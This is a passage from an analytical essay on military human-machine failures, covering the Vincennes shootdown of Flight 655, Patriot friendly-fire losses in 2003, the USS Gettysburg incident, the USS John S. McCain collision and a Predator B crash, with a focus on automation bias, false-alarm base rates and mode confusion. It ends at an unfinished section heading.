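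Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who had been reporting the range whenever the circuit was free, began to report that the aircraft was descending. His own console showed it climbing. Three others in the room agreed that it was descending, though Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had all reached that view independently. The air-warfare adviser passed the report to Rogers without checking the console in front of him. Rogers's large screens could not display altitude, and he was using them mainly to follow the gunboats. He turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

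Some of the crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, recognised the same aircraft as civilian. Two took it for a pilgrimage flight, and others were shouting about a commercial aircraft. Their captain judged it no threat because of its course, the lack of radar signals from it, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. His task was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Fogarty's timeline lists no message passing his judgement to the Vincennes.

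### "Scenario fulfillment" and the reassigned track number

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's reports differed so much from the tapes. They explained it as "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, and an attacker might be expected to descend. He also thought the officer in charge of his team was weak and inexperienced, so he had begun to act as its leader, and others accepted his reports.

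This explanation is plausible but hard to test. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and almost any error that matches a person's expectations would fit their description. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for height, or he may have misread his display and swapped range and height. He testified that he had reported a falling height, which counts against the idea that others misheard him. A misread display fits the evidence better, and a clearer display would do more to prevent that error than psychological screening of the crew.

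Some of the testimony that the aircraft was descending may come from its fall after the missiles hit. The ship's first detailed report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, and one operator remembered the same height at a range of six miles. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

The reuse of the airliner's track number was another complication. Warships that share radar data give each aircraft a number so that they can all refer to it in the same way. The Vincennes first reported the airliner as 4474, while USS Sides reported it as 4131. The Vincennes's computers correctly recognised that both numbers meant one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester joined the network, and 4474 reappeared as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles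 away over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked for 4474 after that would have seen details of the wrong aircraft. One operator called it up for five seconds, about two minutes before the ship fired its missiles.

Fogarty did not blame this reassignment for the reports of a descent, though later retellings often do. He found that no "track crossover" had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding does not rule out a mix-up over 4474, which the recordings only partly support. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the Vincennes later reported for the much slower airliner. But it was above 11,000 feet, and the operator who called it up was not the coordinator who reported the descent. Investigators could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their consoles. The reassigned number may explain the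 wrong speed, but nobody has shown that it explains the wrong height.

### Who answered for Flight 655

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy, and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. He wrote that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility because, he said, the Iranians had started the battle. Fogarty also found that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the battle.

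General George Crist, head of US Central Command, was harder on the air-warfare adviser. He noted that a quick look at the adviser's console would have shown the aircraft climbing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named Lt. Cmdr. Lustig as the officer faulted for failing to verify what he told Rogers. Crist's endorsement included an administrative censure, but the Defense Secretary ordered it withdrawn. The US Department of Defense released the memorandum containing that order with the recipient's name removed.

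Crist thought the last false report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe's view has some support, because the aircraft was already labelled "unknown assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Under standing instructions, ships gave that label to every aircraft coming out of Iran. The crew therefore needed evidence to clear the airliner, and they had under five minutes to find it. Crist said he would have the instruction corrected.

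Fogarty wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Time reported the inquiry's leaked findings under the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But the design was part of the problem. The large screens did not show altitude, and the IFF query stayed behind when its target moved. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look at changing both, and Crowe wanted further work on how the displays presented information to people in a hurry. The firing controls also confused their users. For more than a minute, one operator repeatedly pressed a button to request a radar to guide the missiles, while the officer who had to authorise it responded to the prompt "select weapon" by pressing the wrong buttons.

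### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile killed both its crew. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's Board of Inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's screen wrongly showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew believed the display, queried the target by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

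The system chose the symbol by comparing the Tornado's flight with stored criteria. These criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

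Very little was said beforehand, because the battery could contact few people. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the aircraft around it. The Board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

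The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF was not working. They had checked the switches, but a power failure had probably disabled it, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but a crew would use it only if they knew their IFF had failed. The Patriot battery had also never loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, which is harder to follow, since a loss of power would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

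In April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar in response. The pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

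As in the Washington collision, the two sides largely agreed on the facts of the Tornado's loss, but each gave prominence to the other's equipment. US Central Command said that a failure in the aircraft's IFF had led the Patriot to misidentify it, and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. It found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board listed the Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement and training first, and the Tornado's IFF lower down. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

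### Four false alarms for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which the board rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. That ratio matters a great deal when a crew decides whether to trust an alarm.

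Suppose that a system recognises every real missile and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of friendly flights for one. Among 4,000 flights and one missile it will produce

4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false alarms, and 1 true alarm.

When the missile symbol appears, there is therefore a 1 in 5 chance that it shows a missile, even though the system classifies 99.9 per cent of friendly flights correctly. A crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at friendly aircraft four times out of five. For half of the alarms to be true, the system could misclassify only 1 in 4,000 friendly flights. For nine in ten to be true, it could misclassify only 1 in 36,000.

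The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, but the actual engagements can be counted. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of those targets were friendly. The error rate was probably tiny, because some 60 Patriot units were watching the same airspace and the panel estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal errors in millions of observations would be an impressive record for most machines, but these errors killed three people because there were so many friendly aircraft to misidentify and so few enemy targets.

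The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which was probably even less likely to indicate a real threat. The nine real threats were ballistic missiles, and neither the British nor the American summary records an attack by an anti-radiation missile.

A second check can greatly improve the odds if it is independent of the first. Suppose that 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query and that missiles never answer. Of the four false alarms, only 0.2 on average would also be silent, so an alarm with no IFF reply would be real five times out of six. But the Patriot had already used the missing reply to choose its symbol, so a crew who saw the symbol, sent a query and heard nothing could easily count the same evidence twice. The agreement among the four men on the Vincennes had a similar weakness if some of them were repeating what they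 had heard.

If one alarm in five is real, firing at once makes sense only if losing the Patriot battery would be more than four times as bad as losing a friendly aircraft. A commander could reasonably think so, because a battery has more people in it and protects many others. But the crew could also have waited, and the British Board thought the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting uses up part of the minute available and lets a real missile get closer, so how long to wait depends on the proportion of alarms that are false. The crew's training had not prepared them to think about that proportion.

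The panel found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly". This was "not exactly a surprise", because exercises had shown the same fault, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Shortly before midnight GMT, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to the ship. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile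 reached them, and both survived. The other missile passed a plane length or two behind the second jet. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, Air Force Times reported from the Navy's command investigation.

Two systems should have identified the jets. Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed that evening from about six until just after nine. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, such as displaying out-of-date replies or failing to match a reply to the right aircraft. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the people on watch did not know that the IFF wasn't working. So they had no reason to treat a missing reply as a possible fault.

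The Gettysburg's system tagged the jets as "unknown". On the Vincennes, written instructions had told the crew to treat an "unknown" contact as "assumed enemy". The Gettysburg's crew reached the same conclusion by inference. They wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Given that belief, they reasoned soundly that an unknown object approaching the carrier had to be hostile, and they took the jets for cruise missiles.

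That belief had several causes. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the night's attack, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). People in its control room did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. Commanders then switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors about it. As the jets flew back, the watch was changing and a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The landing meant reducing the cruiser's radar coverage until shortly before it fired the missiles. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also faulty.

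Some messages during the return went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. After the first launch, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's lawyer noticed that a supposed cruise missile now had a friendly marking. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible attack on friendly forces, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reported that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

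The five-minute delay probably did less harm than its length suggests, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Even a prompt order would have come too late for the first jet. It might have stopped the second launch, and it would have protected the third jet if the crew had otherwise gone on to fire at it. The delay shows how hard it was for a warning to get through once the crew were sure they were under attack.

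### Two captains, two standards

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reported that the Navy's investigators found Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had low situational awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

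Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the report, also faulted himself. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk", he wrote, referring to the risk that had built up in the carrier group because of the state of its equipment and its lack of practice together. In his view, an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support for the ships.

The two statements are compatible. Hodges could have fired unreasonably in a situation that Wikoff should not have let develop. But the consequences for the two men were probably unequal. The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025, though The Washington Times (2025) noted that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the published report does not say whether he was removed for cause. The Navy says it held people to account but has redacted their names and any penalties. Wikoff's admission is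 unusual and to his credit, but outsiders cannot tell whether he faced any consequences for it.

In 1988, Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed, writing that "given what was in his mind at the time" no other course was prudent. The Gettysburg's investigators judged Hodges by the "totality of information available" to him, which included what they called "multiple data points" showing that the jets were friendly. If Crowe had considered all the information available to Rogers, he would have had to address the data from the ship's own computers, which showed the airliner climbing. The Gettysburg's investigators would have had to allow for Hodges's sincere belief that he was facing cruise missiles if they had used Crowe's standard.

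Rogers was cleared although 290 people died, and nobody died in the Gettysburg case, so the severity of the result doesn't explain the difference in verdicts. A better justification is that the Gettysburg's faults had been appearing for weeks, and the investigators thought Hodges could have understood and reduced them. Rogers had no comparable warning that a petty officer would misreport an altitude. Even so, the verdicts alone tell us more about the standards the Navy applied than about the two captains.

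The public summaries also left out equipment problems. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) listed three contributing factors: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the carrier group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning willingness to challenge a mistaken decision. It did not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failure had contributed, although its own account describes the IFF fault. Navy officials, however, told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

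### Whether to trust the machine or the person

| | What the system indicated | What the crew believed | Where better information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | A climbing aircraft with a civil code, and one stray military reply | A descending F-14 | On the crew's own consoles, and aboard USS Sides |
| Patriot (the Tornado) | An anti-radiation missile with no IFF reply | The same | In the wider air picture, which the battery could not receive |
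| Gettysburg | Unknown contacts | Cruise missiles | In other data available to the ship, and with the carrier and its aircrews |

A rule that crews should trust the machine would probably have saved Flight 655, because the Aegis data showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code. But the Patriot crew were following that rule when they shot down the Tornado and killed its crew. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that this bias could lead people to surrender their judgement in a crisis. The Patriot crew fit that description, except that they had been trained to trust the system.

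A rule that people should trust their own judgement works no better. The Vincennes crew trusted theirs over correct data, and the Patriot crew had almost nothing besides the screen on which to base a judgement. Neither rule applies to the Gettysburg, because its system offered no identification to accept or reject and the crew made their own.

The Vincennes crew relied on some of what their machine showed them and ignored the rest. The F-14 label came from an IFF display, which they believed over other displays that contradicted it. If they had been told to trust the machine, they would still have had to decide which display to trust.

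This complicates the Defense Science Board's main proposal for Patriot, which was to give operators more involvement and control. The Vincennes crew had plenty of control, and more control would have helped the Patriot crew only if they had also had more information or more time. The British recommendations addressed the lack of information more directly. They included a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check after take-off in which each aircraft answers a query from a control authority. Either would have had a good chance of alerting the Tornado's crew that their own side could not identify them as friendly.

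There is still a good argument for automatic operation. In a heavy attack, a crew may not have time to check each target, and a crew who have learned to doubt every alarm will sometimes doubt a real one. Patriot's designers had that kind of attack in mind. The mistake in 2003 was to keep the same settings and training when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. A crew can use an alarm sensibly if they know how often it is wrong in their conditions and whether their second source of evidence is independent of the first, but none of these three crews knew either.

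### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

Friendly forces have shot down more aircraft during the war between the United States and Iran. In early March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, and all the aircrew survived. The Associated Press (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwait's air defences. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, Rogoway (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account, based on initial reports, that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles. He could not confirm the account but thought it fitted the damage visible on one of the aircraft. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile launches, and the pilot ejected safely.

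Investigators have not published full findings on either incident. In both, as on the Gettysburg, crews were expecting drones or missiles. The public does not yet know what any display showed or what anyone said, so it is too early to blame either the machine or the person.

On 6 December, when US Central Command confirmed the cause of the F-16's loss, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said there was nothing friendly about such attacks and that service members deserved accurate language, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The new term is not obviously more accurate, though he has a point about "friendly". The missile that destroyed the Tornado hit what the Patriot crew aimed at, and the error was in identifying the target. "Incorrect targeting" also draws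 attention to whoever fired, and away from a broken IFF set or a flight plan that nobody passed on.

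## Control passed between consoles: USS John S. McCain and a Predator B drone

The air defence crews were wrong about an aircraft, but operators can also be wrong about what state their own machine is in, which is called mode confusion. Typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on is a mild example. Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that engineers have traditionally left the operator out of safety analysis, except as someone who limits the harm from other hazards. In a 2017 destroyer collision and a 2006 drone crash, the operators made the hazard worse because they did not know which console controlled what.

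### Three minutes on the bridge

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was heading for Singapore at 20 knots through one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, noticed that his helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, had steered the ship alone only six times before, according to Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica. Sanchez ordered the two jobs split, so that Bordeaux would keep steering while Dontrius Mitchell controlled the throttles from the next station, called the lee helm.

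The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* include a timeline taken partly from the McCain's recorded data. At 05:20:39 the lee helm took control of the steering, eight seconds before it received control of either engine throttle. Nobody ordered or noticed the steering transfer, which centred the rudder. Bordeaux had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against a current, so the ship began to turn left. His wheel had no effect, and he reported a loss of steering.

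The steering was working, and Mitchell had control of it without knowing it. The officers responded as if the machinery had failed. They switched to standby steering units and sent sailors to aft steering, an emergency station near the stern.

A second error then made the turn worse. The McCain has two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle, and the console normally links the throttles so that moving one moves both. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that transferring control between stations unlinked the throttles, and that whoever took over had to link them again by hand. The petty officer making the transfer had transferred only the left throttle when he had to stop and announce the steering emergency. The right one followed more than a minute later. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow, Mitchell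 reduced the left throttle, but the right propeller kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds. The ship had turned about 12 degrees to the left in the minute before that order, and it turned about 22 degrees in the 56 seconds after it.

| Time | Station with steering | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | The rudder centred, and nobody noticed the transfer |
| About 05:21 | Lee helm | Bordeaux reported a loss of steering |
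| 05:22:05 | Lee helm | Sanchez ordered 10 knots, and only the left propeller slowed |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | Sailors at the stern took control |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | The bridge took control back by mistake |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Sailors at the stern took control again |
| 05:23:58 | Aft steering | The tanker Alnic MC struck the ship's left side |

The helm and aft steering each had a large red button that took control of the steering for the station where it was pressed. Many of the crew believed that the bridge's button sent control to the stern. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor pressed the bridge's button at 05:23:16 to help the aft station, and so took the steering away from it. A test at the aft station also briefly left the rudder ordered 33 degrees to the left. Right rudder had almost stopped the turn when the tanker hit. Ten sailors died in a sleeping compartment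 that flooded in under a minute, and 48 were injured.

The NTSB concluded that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the bridge's button when Bordeaux first reported the problem. When someone pressed it more than two minutes later, Bordeaux regained control. But the crew were trying to send control to the stern, so they gave it up 11 seconds later.

### What "loss of steering" meant

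Bordeaux's report that he had lost steering was ambiguous. He was right that his wheel no longer moved the rudder, but his officers took him to mean that the whole ship had lost steering. A readback would not have exposed the misunderstanding. The officers needed to ask which station had control, but the Singapore investigators found that nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had failed.

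The ship's recent history made a failure easy to believe. The navigation system had issued alerts on 63 occasions that August, mostly about steering, and most of the problems were quickly fixed. Officers who had dealt with steering faults all month had little reason to look for another explanation, so the alerts probably made them more likely to believe a new fault was real, even though frequent false alarms usually teach people to ignore an alarm.

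The McCain's crew gave other ships little warning. They switched on the two red lights that mark a vessel unable to manoeuvre, but did not sound the whistle or announce the problem by radio, although the captain's standing orders required them to. The Alnic's master had tried to call the destroyer at 05:21:17 and received no reply. When he saw it turn across his bow, he assumed that a warship would be fast enough to pass safely ahead. He could have sounded his whistle or stopped his engine sooner, but the NTSB judged that he could not reasonably have recognised the danger until it was too late to avoid the collision.

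### A captain who distrusted the automation

In the console's normal mode, sailors at both stations had to press a button before steering moved between them. At about 04:36 Sanchez had switched to "backup manual" mode, which let another station take the steering without the consent of the station that had it. The designers had good reason to allow this, because if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors elsewhere need to take over without waiting for an answer.

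Sanchez also had reasons for using backup mode. His engineers had described the system as unstable, and technicians had told him that certain failures were inherent in it. According to Gizmodo, the NTSB recorded his explanation that many destroyer captains used backup mode because it gave more direct control. The captains do not seem to have known what protection they were giving up. Navy investigators later found that nobody had clearly told ships' crews about the system's "known vulnerabilities".

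Sanchez had good reason to distrust the automation, but his choice of manual control made it easier to lose control of the ship. As with the Patriot, a general rule about trusting the machine would not have helped, because he needed to know which functions backup mode removed.

The screens did show which station controlled the steering, in green text slightly larger than ordinary print. In *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, ProPublica describes building a replica of the console from manuals, photographs and interviews. Its staff found that the setting was easy to miss and that the Navy's manual did not mention the control that linked the throttles.

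Investigators never established exactly how control of the steering moved between consoles. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor denied touching anything that could have transferred it. The Navy and the NTSB ruled out a malfunction because the system's logs showed none, so the Navy inferred that someone on watch must have transferred control. The NTSB thought the transfer had probably been initiated at the lee helm. These inferences are reasonable because the logged transfers fit the ship's movements, but they rely on the system's own logs to rule out a malfunction, which is a weak basis for blaming a particular sailor.

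The Navy's report also confuses steering with speed control. Its narrative correctly states that Sanchez ordered only the speed control moved, but its findings fault supervisors for not ordering the steering moved to the lee helm, "as would have been appropriate to accomplish the Commanding Officer's order". This is presumably a drafting error, but the Navy had two months and the ship's logs to prepare the report, while Bordeaux and Mitchell had to keep the two functions apart in the dark.

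### Two explanations from the same facts

The Navy named three causes: a loss of situational awareness after mistakes with the steering and propulsion controls, a failure to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and the watch team's poor knowledge of the controls. It called the captain's responsibility for his ship "absolute", but added that no single person bore full responsibility. Its press statement, *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), was harsher, attributing the collision primarily to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance".

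The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identified the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It listed the crew's loss of awareness, their failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, and the use of backup mode as contributing factors.

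The Navy's phrase about procedural compliance is fair for the missing radio call and whistle signals, but not for the transfer of control that began the emergency. According to NTSB findings reprinted in PassageMaker, the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to move control between stations, so the crew had none to follow. The Navy's press statement also acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his deputy, had been properly trained to operate the console in a steering emergency. When a whole team lacks training, the decisions to install an unfamiliar system without providing that training explain more than complacency does.

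The Navy had a stronger case over Sanchez's preparations. Three of his officers had advised him to call up a larger, more experienced bridge team before entering the strait, but he scheduled that team for 06:00 instead. The Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely with that team in place. Sanchez had wanted to give his sailors another hour of sleep. The NTSB found that the watch team, and Mitchell in particular, were acutely fatigued, so Sanchez was right that fatigue was a risk. But he gave it too much weight relative to the risk of crossing heavy traffic with an inexperienced helmsman.

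The NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. Its statement of probable cause does not include this finding. The closest reference to the equipment there is the clause about backup mode.

### Who paid for it

The Navy had finished disciplining people a year before the NTSB adopted its report in June 2019. The Navy first charged Sanchez with negligent homicide and hazarding a vessel. Prosecutors withdrew both charges when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, according to Task & Purpose's *McCain Skipper Was Fined After Accepting Responsibility For The Collision*. He forfeited $6,000 in pay, received a reprimand and asked to retire.

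USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reported that Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler also pleaded guilty to dereliction, for not training the bridge sailors adequately. Butler himself had received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction on the system. He asked to keep his rank, which was worth another $200,000 in retirement pay, but the judge reduced it, so he may have lost far more than his captain was fined. The Navy also demoted Bordeaux, and it fired or forced out five commanders senior to Sanchez, four of them admirals. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed the console or decided to install it.

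Butler admitted that he should have paid more attention to training. But neither he nor Sanchez had designed the console or written the Navy's manual for it, and senior officers had waived the requirement for the McCain to carry a technician trained to maintain the console. These limits on their control matter because, as ProPublica reported, Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, had told reporters that nothing before that summer's two destroyer collisions was outside the control of the captains and crews.

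The judge at Sanchez's court-martial said that the "single overarching failure" seemed to be in understanding how the console worked, according to Stars and Stripes' *Former USS John S McCain commander pleads guilty in plea deal*. By then the Navy had warned destroyer crews about the risk of transferring control by accident and told captains to split steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system. Sanchez had given the same order, but in heavy traffic and without planning it.

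### Physical throttles

In August 2019 the Navy said it would return its destroyers to physical throttles. Sailors had overwhelmingly preferred them in a survey, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). The Navy planned to fit the throttles, with simpler touch screens, on new destroyers and 32 existing ones.

The surveyed sailors' preference for physical throttles has a sound basis, although what sailors like may differ from what prevents accidents. Two levers at different angles would have shown Mitchell, and anyone looking over his shoulder, that the propellers were set to different speeds. According to Task & Purpose, the NTSB noted that physical controls give "immediate and tactile feedback". But new throttles would have done nothing about the first error, which involved the steering. Bordeaux was already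 holding a physical wheel, which was no longer connected to the rudder.

### The same lever with two functions

The pilots of the Predator B that crashed in Arizona in 2006 had physical levers too. US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, used the drone to watch the Mexican border, and armed forces fly the same type under the name MQ-9 Reaper. The crew worked at two nearly identical consoles in a ground station at an Army airfield. Normally the pilot flew the aircraft from one console and a colleague operated its camera from the other.

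Both consoles had the same levers, but the levers' functions depended on which console was flying the aircraft, according to the NTSB text in Aviation Accident Summaries. The condition lever opened or closed the engine's fuel valve on the flying console and adjusted the camera's iris on the other. A camera operator could therefore leave the lever in a position that was harmless for filming but would shut off the fuel if that console took over the flying.

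This happened in the early hours of 25 April. The pilot's console locked up, as the consoles had done repeatedly before, so he moved control to the second one. The checklist for the switch required him to match the levers first. He did not use the checklist, and the fuel valve closed. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He then shut down the ground station's link, expecting the drone to follow its lost-signal routine of climbing and flying a set route until someone regained contact. Without engine power, it could not climb. It crashed in a sparsely populated residential area near Nogales, and nobody was hurt.

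Like the McCain's officers, the pilot used an emergency procedure for a fault that had not occurred, and lost time the pilot could have used to find the real fault.

This was the NTSB's first investigation of an unmanned aircraft accident, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Cites Wide Range of Safety Issues in First Investigation*. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. The pilot had flown 3,571 hours but only 27 on this type, and the border agency had let him fly it on condition that an instructor was present. In a letter of recommendations, the NTSB listed the associated factors as repeated unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and the border agency's inadequate surveillance of its drone programme, but did not include the lever with two functions.

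The same agency therefore listed the operator first among the causes at Nogales and the organisation first in the McCain collision. The difference is defensible because the Predator's pilot had a checklist that would have prevented the accident, whereas the McCain's crew had no written procedure for the transfer. But the checklist had to prevent a camera setting from stopping an engine, and designers could have removed that hazard, for instance by making the console block the transfer until the levers matched.

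### Would a trained crew have recovered?

Soon after the crash at Nogales, FlightGlobal reported from preliminary NTSB information that "operator error" was the cause. The phrase accurately describes what the pilot did, but it does not explain why omitting one step could stop the engine, or why an experienced pilot could not tell that he had stopped it. One way to test how much the phrase explains is to imagine another person with the same training in the same seat. A different helmsman would probably have made little difference on the McCain, since the captain and his officers also misunderstood what had happened. The individual matters more in the Predator crash, because another pilot might well have used the checklist.

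There is good evidence for the opposing argument, that complicated machines will always have modes and that trained crews manage them. Other destroyers had used the McCain's navigation system for years without a major accident. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a ship that lost steering control on the bridge because of a similar error while refuelling alongside another vessel. Within about a minute, its chief engineer had contacted the bridge, found the mistake and returned control.

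If the McCain's crew had been as quick, Bordeaux would have regained steering at about 05:22, just before the order to slow down that sharpened the turn. The tanker was then several hundred yards away, and the destroyer had turned only about 12 degrees off its course, so the ships would very probably have missed each other. Training and a clear procedure might have saved ten lives even with the same poor console, and both are quicker to provide than new equipment for a whole fleet.

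But the same Navy document describes another ship, also refuelling alongside, on which faulty compass displays misled a specially qualified helmsman. They seemed to show the ship turning right, so he steered up to 20 degrees left to correct it. He and the safety officer beside him thought they might have lost steering. By the time the captain announced that they had, the stern was swinging towards the ship alongside. Training did not help them recognise the false reading quickly enough.

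The years without a major accident are also weaker evidence than they seem. The Navy's system for tracking equipment problems had no reports about this console until 2018, although the McCain's officers had listed it as a major problem by March 2017. Crews who lost control for a few seconds and recovered may have rebooted the system and carried on, as the McCain's technicians usually did. Without records of those cases, nobody can tell whether crews on other destroyers usually caught the error or rarely made it.

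## Air strikes ordered through a chain of messages and databases: Arghandab, Kunduz and Minab

The sailors on the McCain's bridge misunderstood one another while standing a few feet apart. In an air strike, the person who knows what a building is may be thousands of miles from the person who fires on it, and may have recorded that knowledge years earlier. The information passes between them in radio calls, coordinates, sensor images and database entries. In the American strikes in Arghandab (2014), Kunduz (2015) and Minab (2026), its meaning was lost at different points along the way.

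### Arghandab: "no strobes"

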